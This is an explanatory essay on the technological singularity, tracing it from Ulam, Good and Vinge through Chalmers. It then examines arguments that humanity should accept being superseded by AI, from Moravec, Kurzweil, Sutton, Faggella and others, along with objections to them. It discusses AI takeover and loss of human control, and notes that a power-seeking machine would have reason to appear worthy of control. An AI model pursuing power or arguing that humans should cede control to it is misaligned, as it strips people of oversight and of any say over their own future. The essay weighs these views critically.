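# Whether the singularity would end human affairs, and whether humanity could refuse it

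## What the claim says and where it comes from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so deep that human life as we know it could not go on. The earliest known use of the word in this sense is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of computing, who died in February 1957. His friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, wrote it at the request of the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them centred on the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

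This is thin evidence for what von Neumann believed. The sentence is Ulam's account of a conversation, and Ulam did not record which of them chose the word "singularity" or what either man concluded. It appears between a remark on the aesthetics of mathematics and a paragraph on von Neumann's sense of humour. The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, warning that he had written it in haste. The draft already contained the sentence, and Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam also had mixed views of von Neumann as a forecaster. He called most of his friend's forecasts about the Second World War amazingly correct, but added that von Neumann had then expected another calamity almost at once, and that it never came.

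Ulam's phrase "as we know them" means that the present way of living would give way to another. Retellings often leave the phrase out, which turns the sentence into a claim that human affairs would stop. Nothing in the obituary requires that reading. Just before this sentence, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", which presupposes that there will still be human minds. Ulam also doesn't mention thinking machines in this passage, although the idea that machines might take over was older. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing as writing in 1951 that people should at some stage expect machines "to take control". Other writers only later connected this idea with the word "singularity".

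### The borrowed mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a well-defined value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as a positive number x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. A quantity that grew over time as 1/(T − t) would do the same as the date t approached T. Exponential growth does not, because something that doubles every year still has a finite size on every date. Critics of the singularity idea emphasize this difference.

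"Essential singularity" is also a technical term in mathematics. Near such a point a function approaches no limit, not even an infinite one, and comes as close as one likes to every possible value. Ulam may have meant this, or he may have used "essential" in its plain sense. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. The method cannot extend a function through an essential singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest a fairly modest idea, that at some point the past stops being a guide to the future.

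Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took his comparison from physics instead. His list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, gives a January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* as his first published piece on the subject. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes his prediction there that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". A black hole has a singularity at its centre and an event horizon around it, a boundary that light cannot escape. The Long Now Foundation's account of the metaphor cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that the ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. The comparison is about what an observer can know, since someone who cannot see past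 an event horizon cannot tell whether a traveller who crossed it is still alive.

### From faster progress to superhuman minds

Irving John Good supplied the mechanism that most later writers rely on. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war. The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, traces the idea to 1960, when IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, began from the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His argument runs as follows:

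1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
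5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied reasoning missing from the fourth step. If people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor. Chalmers then restated the whole argument as a chain of premises: there will be human-level AI, soon afterwards there will be AI beyond the most intelligent human, and soon after that there will be superintelligence, which he defines as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is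 beyond a mouse. In looser use, a superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The argument assumes that intelligence can be compared between systems, and Chalmers concedes that a critic might deny this.

He also qualified each premise with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A government ban on the research would be active prevention. So someone can accept all of Good's reasoning about what machines could do and still think that people could refuse to let them do it.

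Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, though the two might happen together. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four, so within four years there would be infinitely many doublings, which would be a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Chalmers says that physics rules out the infinite version, but he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit. He calls the infinite case the "very strict" sense of "singularity". His own "core" sense is Good's intelligence explosion, with or without the gain in speed. People also use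 the word in a "loose" sense, which fits Ulam's sentence best, for any ever faster change with unpredictable results.

Like Ulam's "as we know them", Good's proviso about docility is often left out. Barrat complains that people who quote the passage nearly always stop before it, as Chalmers and the quotation site organism.earth do. The proviso marks the limit of what Good had shown, because his argument concerns how intelligent the machines would be compared with people and leaves open who would be in charge. Good later became pessimistic about this. In a 1998 biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good wrote that "survival" in his opening sentence should perhaps be "extinction".

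Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. In the essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: a computer that becomes superhumanly intelligent, a large network that becomes so together with its users, an interface so close that computer and user together count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge quoted Ulam in full, but said that von Neumann still seemed to have been thinking of "normal progress", whereas he himself saw superhuman minds as the essence of the singularity. Without them, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches that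 society never properly absorbed.

Vinge compares the break with the rise of humans to show how large it would be. Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, which works by trial and error in the world itself. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argues that minds able to run such experiments faster still would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals. The change in definition also changed what has to be shown. Under Ulam's wording, one would look at how fast technology and ways of life are changing, but Vinge's definition makes that speed at most a symptom.

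### Three schools

The word "singularity" had so many meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which he founded, sorted its users into three schools. He gave each school a fairly cautious core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past understates how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
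| Event horizon | Minds smarter than human ones will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict a mind smarter than their own, so the future after it is wholly unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can improve minds create a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process runs quickly to superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

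Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict what computers will do in 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecaster is assuming that a world shaped by such minds is predictable, which the event-horizon school denies, and that progress keeps its old pace after machines take over the research, which the intelligence-explosion school denies. A successful forecast from a smooth curve is thus some evidence for accelerating change and, if anything, evidence against the other two strong claims.

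### Three readings of "could not continue"

The schools disagree about how the change would come. Separately, writers on the singularity describe at least three different outcomes for people.

The mildest version is about forecasting: nobody living before the singularity can say what will follow it. The second is transformation, in which work, family, politics and perhaps the human body change beyond recognition while people go on running their own affairs. The gravest is that humans are superseded, meaning that other minds replace them in making the decisions that shape the future, whether or not humans survive. Extinction is the extreme case of this. Vinge moves between all of these in a few pages. He writes of a point where "our models must be discarded", of a regime as unlike the human past as humans are unlike the lower animals, and of the physical extinction of the human race as "one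 possibility".

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Forecasts can fail completely in a world that people still run; nobody in 1700 could have described the year 2000, yet humans were in charge the whole time. Conversely, people might correctly foresee that they would lose a contest with a superintelligence even if they could not foresee anything it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level. But a weak player can still predict that they will lose to it. Even the claim about forecasting is disputed. In September 1998, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated with Vinge, on an email list for futurists, whether humans could understand more advanced beings at all.

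Rapid transformation also does not show that people are losing control. Farming and industry changed almost everything about daily life, but humans still made the decisions. New medicines, mass unemployment or a tenfold rise in output would show that life was changing quickly. To show that humans were being superseded, we would need to know which decisions AI systems make and whether people could take those decisions back. People might give up decisions on purpose (a handover), or lose their influence through seizure or slow drift (disempowerment). Slow disempowerment could happen without the world looking especially dramatic.

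Good's argument does not go this far, because a machine could be far more intelligent than humans and still be docile. Vinge argues by analogy that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The analogy has some force, because a large difference in intelligence usually determines which species has control. But rabbits did not design humans, so the analogy cannot settle the disputed question of whether people could keep control of machines they design.

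### The machines in question

The abstract of Good's paper in his university's repository, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2005), includes the guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely use vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading AI systems are indeed artificial neural networks, programs that consist largely of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer runs the network on enormous amounts of text and other material and changes the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. The result is called a model, and running it to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, which means the chips, data centres and power behind the system. A rule that stopped training would prevent new models but leave existing ones running.

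Developers do not write out a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply read what it will pursue. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, and it covers much of what Good meant by "docile". His feedback loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. The loop is "full" when no human takes part. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides it into better software, better chip technology and greater chip production. The paper expects AI to automate the software part first and chip production last. Chip production also has the longest delays because it depends on building new factories.

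In late 2026, part of this loop is running, with people still involved. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI (September 2026), in "Research acceleration", announced an "automated research intern" that handles well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the research priorities. In an outside test, "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?", Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. No company has announced a system that builds its successor without human involvement.

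Some leaders of these companies nevertheless say that the singularity has arrived. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity". He also called the transition "one crazy exponential" without a single tipping point, a view that fits the accelerating-change school and differs from Vinge's. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that the singularity had begun that year, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has spoken only of its "foothills". Such a claim may be true in Chalmers's loose sense but false in his core sense, and neither sense implies that humans have been superseded.

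### Two questions and four answers

Whether such a point would come if people simply carried on is a separate question from whether people could refuse it. Chalmers's premises bear on the first question and his defeaters on the second, and a person may be confident about one and unsure about the other.

There are four main answers. Some hold that humanity should accept the singularity, even if other minds supersede it, and a few of them liken it to the Omega point of the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a final state in which all minds converge. Others want to halt the development of more capable general AI, or to pace it by limiting its rate and setting safety conditions on each step. A third group thinks that nobody can refuse the singularity, since anyone who holds back only lets a rival get there first; Vinge argued this in 1993, and von Neumann had doubted that prohibition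 could work in a 1955 essay. A fourth group thinks the singularity will not happen, either because progress will slow or because intelligence is not something that can grow explosively.

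## The view that humans should accept being superseded

People who would accept being superseded disagree about what should take over. Some expect newly built machines to replace humanity. Others expect people to become the new minds themselves, through brain implants and eventually software copies of their brains. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls the first camp "AI successionists". They regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if humans then died out. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, who opposes both camps, objects that this name obscures the second. Torres thinks most enthusiasts in Silicon Valley want posthuman minds to be transformed versions of people. This section calls the first position replacement and the second merger, because some objections apply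 to only one of them.

### Teilhard's Omega point

The idea that history is heading towards a higher kind of mind is older than AI, and its best-known version is religious. It comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a priest and palaeontologist. In the 1920s he began to lecture on how evolution related to Catholic doctrine, and Church authorities came to suspect him of denying original sin. They sent him to China and barred him from publishing, so his main book, *The Phenomenon of Man*, written in the 1930s, came out only in 1955, after his death. He asked people to read it as a scientific treatise, not as theology.

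The book starts from a trend of matter arranging itself into more complex forms over time, from particles to atoms, molecules, cells, animals, and then animals with large nervous systems. Teilhard held that consciousness grows along with complexity, and that even simple matter has a faint inner side. In humans, consciousness became able to reflect on itself. As people shared their thoughts, they formed the noosphere, a layer of thought around the earth comparable to the biosphere, the layer of living things.

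Teilhard next argued that a growing population cannot spread out for ever because the earth is a sphere. People press against one another, communicate more and organise themselves more tightly. He called these pressures "forces of compression", and doubted that humanity would have come to much on an unlimited surface. Extrapolating from this trend, he concluded that the noosphere would finally draw together into a single centre, the Omega point.

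Teilhard identified this centre with Christ and gave it five properties. He thought it must already exist, because only something real could draw evolution towards it. It is personal, because persons would lose by uniting in something impersonal. It is transcendent, meaning it stands outside the evolution it completes, and autonomous, meaning it does not depend on the physical universe to continue. It is also irreversible, so nothing that reaches it can perish, even after the stars have burned out.

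Teilhard's Omega point concerns people uniting, and it gives little support to replacing them. He thought that each person becomes more distinct in a true union, and he was interested in the early computers of his lifetime as aids to shared human thought. Those who now use "Omega point" for the moment when machines supersede humans keep his idea of a destination but drop most of the rest of his view.

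The extrapolation is the weak step in the argument, because increased complexity in some lines of descent is poor evidence that anything is pulling them. Teilhard attributed the pull to a spiritual "radial" energy that draws things towards greater complexity, which he distinguished from "tangential" energy, the ordinary kind that physicists measure. Nobody has measured radial energy. The biologist Peter Medawar, who reviewed the book harshly, suggested that it might amount to what engineers call information, but in that case it would not draw evolution towards anything.

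### Tipler's Omega point

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist, tried to turn the Omega point into a prediction of physics. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he described a universe that stops expanding, collapses and ends in a single point, with life surviving until the end. This requires the universe to contain enough matter for gravity to reverse the expansion. Life has to spread through the whole universe in time to steer the collapse, so that space shrinks faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply energy. Computation also has to continue without limit, although the time left is finite.

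A simplified example shows how the last condition could in principle be met. Suppose the universe ends at time T and a computer's speed at time t is proportional to 1/(T − t). The number of steps it completes between time 0 and time t is then proportional to ln(T/(T − t)), which grows without bound as t approaches T. Beings running on such a computer would think infinitely many thoughts before the end, so their lives would seem endless to them. Tipler added that they would have enough computing power to simulate everyone who had ever lived, which he equated with the resurrection of the dead.

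In 1998 astronomers measuring distant exploding stars, known as type Ia supernovae, found that the expansion of the universe was speeding up, which undercut the first condition. If the expansion keeps accelerating, the universe will never recollapse and Tipler's Omega point will never happen. Tipler maintained that the laws of physics still require a collapse, and he suggested that living things would halt the acceleration, which assumes much of what he had set out to prove. In 2025 a paper in the *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society* argued that the expansion is slowing down, a minority view that would make a recollapse possible again. Even if it is right, nobody has shown that life will fill the universe or could steer it. The cosmologist George Ellis called Tipler's book "a masterpiece of pseudoscience" in a review for *Nature*.

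### Children, mergers and gods

Later writers mostly made the case without appealing to God or the end of the universe. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's offspring. People inherit their bodies through genes and their knowledge and skills through culture. Culture changes much faster than genes and accounts for most of the difference between a modern person and a prehistoric one. Machines will be able to carry all of this culture and add to it without human help. If descent through culture counts as real descent, such machines are humanity's children. Good parents want their children to outdo them, and they eventually make way for them, so Moravec concluded that people should give the machines a good start and then retire.

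Moravec's premise about inheritance looks more plausible now than it did in 1988, because today's language models learn from human writing. But a machine could learn a culture without caring about what its members care about, just as a confidence trickster may know a family's history perfectly without caring about the family. Human children also tend to share their parents' basic drives and affections because they share their biology, whereas developers would have to produce anything similar in a machine by training. Moravec's comparison of machines to children therefore assumes that someone has solved the alignment problem.

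The inventor Ray Kurzweil argues that humans need not be superseded, because they could become the new minds themselves. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he treats a person as a pattern. He reasons that a person persists while the matter in their body changes, so what persists must be the way the matter is organised, and a different material could be organised in the same way. He expects people to add machine intelligence to their brains gradually over many years, with no moment at which one person stops and another begins. By 2045, his date for the singularity, machine intelligence would be about a billion times greater than that of all human brains. But because it would have grown out of people, "the intelligence that will emerge will continue to represent the human civilization".

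Kurzweil also estimated that a computer would need about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a brain does in general, and perhaps 10^19 to reproduce a particular person's brain. His last stage is close to Teilhard in spirit. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, quotes his forecast that "vastly expanded human intelligence (predominantly nonbiological) spreads through the universe". The hope of merging with machines has influential supporters. According to Torres, Sam Altman has argued that it is the only way people can survive superintelligence.

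Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan and China, expected the dispute over building superhuman machines to end in a war. His book *The Artilect War* (2005) is about "artilects", artificial intellects with trillions of trillions of times the capacity of a human mind. The people he called Cosmists want to build them. They argue that if such a godlike being is possible, creating it would be the greatest thing humans could ever do, and that a species which refused out of fear would be choosing to stay small. Their opponents, the Terrans, reply that nobody can know how an artilect would treat people, and that it might kill them with as little concern as people have when they kill a mosquito. They say nobody should ever build one, because even a modest chance of extinction is too high.

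De Garis thought the Terrans would have to strike before the first artilect existed, and that the Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. He expected a war fought with late twenty-first-century weapons to kill billions. He placed the Cyborgists between the two groups. They would turn themselves into artilects by adding components to their own brains, and he expected the Terrans to regard them as the same threat. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists but admitted to being torn.

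The war is a conjecture that depends on neither side ever compromising, but it raises the possibility that people will resist, which Moravec's picture of a contented retirement leaves out. On 5 October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", and the reaction gives some idea of the feeling involved. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) includes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called the post terrifying, among the critics who took it to mean that machines should replace humans. Musk did not quite write that, since he left open what happens to humans afterwards.

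### Sutton's argument and Faggella's test

Richard Sutton shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning, the method by which machines learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he set out four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
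3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent agents around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, a claim that covers both replacement and merger. He grants that the outcome could be good or bad. Because the four steps are predictions, someone could accept all of them and be appalled by the outcome.

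Sutton welcomes succession partly because building a mind would mean that people had succeeded in understanding their own, after thousands of years of trying. He also asks his listeners to take the point of view of the universe rather than that of humans. He sees four great stages: dust gave rise to stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed things. Animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, just as parents make intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. Designers do understand what they make, he says, so they can change it quickly and on purpose, and designed minds can go on to design others. He says it is "our choice" whether to regard these minds as our offspring or as strangers. He adds that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. In his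 summary of a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles (Sutton, in *The future of AI*), he recommends embracing AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

The contrast between replication and design does not fit present AI very well. Developers cannot tell by inspecting a finished network what it will pursue, so they are in much the same position as the parents in Sutton's contrast. Sutton complained to Patel that large language models are "so uncontrolled, so unknown" that they are a poor way to do science. He expects future AI to learn from experience instead of from human data, but a system that learned its aims from experience might be even harder to understand.

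Patel accepted all four steps but pressed Sutton on the choice to feel kinship. He pointed out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He also argued that favouring change in general is not enough, since someone in Russia before the revolution had good reason to want change but would still have been wise to ask what kind of change was coming. Patel suggested giving AIs sound values without planning their lives, as parents do with children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* also reports him disputing that the goals of AI systems should always match human ones.

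Sutton set one condition of his own, that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his first step. If no one can act for humanity as a whole, no one can accept or decline succession on its behalf. And if succession will happen whatever anyone wants, it is not voluntary for those who do not want it.

Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, is more selective about successors. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* introduces his idea of a "worthy successor", which is roughly a being so capable and morally valuable that you would be glad for it, rather than humanity, to decide the future of life. He argues that humans are valuable because of their "potentia", his term for the range of powers by which living things survive and act, and because of the experiences that go with those powers. Humans have more of these than worms do, but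 are unlikely to have the most possible. If another being had far more, the reasons for preferring human control to control by worms would also favour that being over humans.

This argument is conditional, so a person could accept it and still oppose every AI system that anyone is now building. It would also be hard to apply in practice, because people would have to judge the worthiness of a machine more capable than themselves, and a machine seeking power for other reasons would have a strong incentive to appear worthy.

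### Whether anyone would be there

Scott Alexander wrote *Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on his blog, in answer to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and to "effective accelerationists", who want technology to advance as fast as possible. He first asks whether humanity's successors would be conscious. If they were not, they could build cities across the galaxy and nobody would ever enjoy them. In one scenario he describes, the successor is a cloud of tiny robots that turns everything into paperclips. It has no art or philosophy, does science only to make paperclips better, and erases the records of human history because they contain usable atoms. Alexander expects something between this and a future full of recognisable robot civilisations.

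Some supporters of succession agree, and require that the successors be conscious. The astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, takes this position in Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees regards humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new, designed form of intelligence. The requirement answers the objection in principle, but there is no accepted test of whether a machine meets it. Kurzweil concedes that no objective test could settle the matter, and predicts that people will generally come to believe machines that claim to have feelings. That belief would be weak evidence, because a system trained on human writing has learned how people describe their feelings and could make such claims whether or not it had any.

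A supporter might reply with a calculation. Let H be the value of a future under human control, V the value of a future of conscious successors, and p the probability that the successors are conscious. If a future of unconscious successors is worth nothing, replacement has the higher expected value whenever pV is greater than H. For example, if V is a million times H, p only has to exceed one in a million.

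The calculation leaves out at least two other options. People could wait until they knew more about p, and the delay may matter little if the future lasts for billions of years. They could also create conscious machines and still keep their own place in the world. The value of new minds is a reason to create them and treat them well, but a further argument is needed to show that humans should therefore give up control or disappear. Torres supplies a version of that argument when warning that coexistence would not last, because once posthumans ran the world, ordinary people would be useless to them and would use up resources they wanted. If Torres is right, humans should expect to lose out, but it does not follow that they should approve.

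### Evolution as a guide

Teilhard, Kurzweil and Sutton all draw encouragement from the direction of evolution. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Sutton told an audience that AI is the inevitable next step in the evolution of the universe. But it isn't clear that evolution has such a direction. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that life began near the minimum possible complexity, so random change could only spread towards greater complexity. The maximum complexity of living things would then tend to rise over time even if nothing favoured complexity. Most organisms are still bacteria, and many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors.

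Even if evolution has a direction, that gives nobody a reason to approve of where it leads. Ageing and the death of the sun are predictable too, and natural selection also produced smallpox and wasps that eat caterpillars alive. Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, insisted in an 1893 lecture that the ethical progress of society depends on combating the "cosmic process", not on imitating it. A supporter of succession can answer that later stages are better, not merely later, because they contain more knowledge, say, or more experience. That is a legitimate argument, but it depends on the value of knowledge and experience, and evolution adds nothing to it. The same objection applies to merger when its supporters present it as the next epoch.

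David Shapiro used to believe in replacement, and in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) he still finds part of the case compelling. He writes that humans are organic machines and that there is no scientific reason they must always be superior to other machines. He is probably right about the science. But proof that machines can surpass people in every ability would not settle whether people ought to make way for them, just as nobody has to give their house to a cleverer neighbour.

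### Consent

Torres estimates that about 8.3 billion people, roughly the entire world population, do not want superintelligent machines or any other digital beings to take over. The figure is rhetorical, but the view that humanity should step aside does seem to be very rare. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which discusses a *Wall Street Journal* essay on the technology industry's "cheerful apocalyptics", describes a current of opinion within that one industry. If a few of these people brought about a succession, they would be deciding humanity's future for everyone else.

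Sutton replies that most people have never had much influence over events such as who controls nuclear weapons. This is a fair description but a poor defence, since the usual conclusion is that people should have more say over nuclear weapons. A better reply is that every generation gives way to the next without being asked. Yet parents choose to have children, children do not usually kill their parents to make room, and old people keep their rights and savings. A succession that respected all of this would be slow. Every living person could carry on as before, and humanity would dwindle because fewer people chose to have human children.

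ACM Ubiquity's *An Evolutionary Singularity* retells the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument in *Sapiens* that people will change themselves by biological engineering, by combining their bodies with machines and by creating inorganic life. Harari expects the new powers to be so attractive that nobody will resist them for long. Even if the new beings were entirely kind, he argues, ordinary humans would die out because they would want to join them. This meets the objection from consent better than anything in Sutton, but Harari sees a problem with it. People may soon be able to engineer their desires as well, and he thinks the real question is then "What do we want to want?" Someone who has been altered to welcome their own replacement has consented only in a weak sense.

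The objection from consent is weaker against merger, which individuals could choose one at a time. But if merged people were far more capable, those who declined might no longer be able to earn a living or affect an election, so refusing would not have kept them in the world they had chosen. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) found that some AI workers in San Francisco regard a deliberate handover of government to benevolent machines as one of the better outcomes. Such a handover raises a form of the same worry.

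### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recalls an argument at a party in which Page accused Musk of being a "speciesist", someone who treats other forms of life as inferior merely because they are made of silicon. The word is meant to recall "racist", and suggests that favouring people because of their species is wrong in the same way as favouring them because of their skin colour.

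The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams answered this charge in "The Human Prejudice", an essay mainly about animals that was published in 2006, after his death. He observed that racists seldom offer "he is white" as a sufficient reason and instead invent claims about intelligence or character. People do openly give "she is a human being" as a reason in ordinary moral life, and they can do so without believing that humans matter most to the universe. Williams thought that humans value things from their own point of view, and that the universe has no point of view from which anything matters. If he is right, no one can accept Sutton's invitation to take the universe's point of view.

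Williams then imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that it would be better to manage humans or get rid of them. Their reasoning may be good by their own standards, but he thought a human could reasonably stop arguing and ask, "Which side are you on?"

Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to popularise the charge of speciesism, replied that people ask that question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone with doubts. This is a good reply because it shows that loyalty to one's own kind has limits as a justification and would not excuse torturing conscious machines for fun. But refusing to build our own replacement needs less justification than the conduct in Singer's examples, because it harms nobody who already exists. A father who feeds his own child first is also partial, and he does no wrong. This defence will be harder to make once conscious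 machines are running, which is a reason to settle the question before building them.

Critics also have a theory about why the view spreads. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that people who work on a technology they believe to be dangerous feel a tension between that belief and their wish to do good. They can relieve it by deciding that replacement would be fine, drawing on ideas already in circulation, such as the belief that humanity is wicked. This may well be true of some people, but it has no bearing on whether the arguments are sound, and a fear of death could explain opposition to succession just as well.

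### Whether a merger would preserve anyone

Williams's defence of partiality applies mainly to replacement. If Kurzweil is right, merged minds would be people, so a person could side with humanity and still welcome them. Merging instead raises the question of whether the person who starts the process would still exist at the end.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagines moving a mind gradually from a brain to a computer. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that behaves exactly as that layer does, connects the program in its place and removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer. In his paper on the singularity, Chalmers has an engineer replace 1% of the brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that the patient dies in any particular month, and if they survive every month,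 they survive the whole process.

Chalmers also considers a case in which the machine copies the brain without harming it. The original patient, who gets up and goes home, would not agree to be shot on the grounds that the copy would live on. Yet the copy may have the same organisation as the program produced by the gradual process. If a person is just a pattern, it is hard to see why the gradual patient survives and the copied one would not. Kurzweil saw this difficulty and relied on continuity. But the argument from small steps is less secure than it looks, because a series of changes can turn a thing into something else even if no single change does, as when a heap of sand is removed grain by grain.

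In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has memories, intentions and a character suitably connected with yours, even if that person is not identical to you. This connection can be stronger or weaker. Parfit's view helps Kurzweil with the problem of copying, but it counts against him once the mind is greatly improved. Someone whose mind had grown a billionfold might have about as much in common with their original self as an adult has with an infant, or far less. On Parfit's account, the connection that matters would weaken as the improvement went on.

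The question of consciousness also arises here, with more at stake for the individual. If computer circuits cannot support experience, a person who replaced their brain with them bit by bit would gradually lose consciousness while still appearing, even in conversation, to feel fine. Susan Schneider, a philosopher of mind and AI, warns in *Artificial You* (2019) that people might end their lives this way without knowing it. Chalmers thinks a gradual fading is unlikely, because the person would have to be badly wrong about their own experience at every stage while reasoning normally. This is a serious argument, but no one has tested it.

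Merger also has a practical problem of timing. Kurzweil's proposal depends on people being able to join their brains to computers before machines can run the world without people, or soon after. So far AI is ahead. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, while implants that read brain signals mainly help paralysed patients speak or control a computer, and make nobody more intelligent. If AI stays ahead, people who hoped to merge would need permission from machines that had already superseded them.

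Bakewell, a writer on the history of humanism, rejects both versions. In her view, one ends human existence and the other turns humans into something like gods, but both treat humanity as it is now as a stage to leave behind. A supporter of merger can reply that people have always changed themselves, with writing, spectacles and vaccines, and that Bakewell's liking for the present stage doesn't oblige anyone else to stop there. Her objection is strongest against those who claim that everyone ought to move on, but against someone who only wants to change themselves, it amounts to a preference for a different life.

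## The views that humanity should refuse or slow down

People who do not want other minds to supersede humanity disagree about what to do. Some would refuse to build superintelligence, permanently or until its makers have met strict conditions. Others would keep building more capable AI, but at a limited rate and with safety conditions on each step. Refusal is the older position, and its best-known early advocate worried about more than AI.

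### Joy's case for relinquishment

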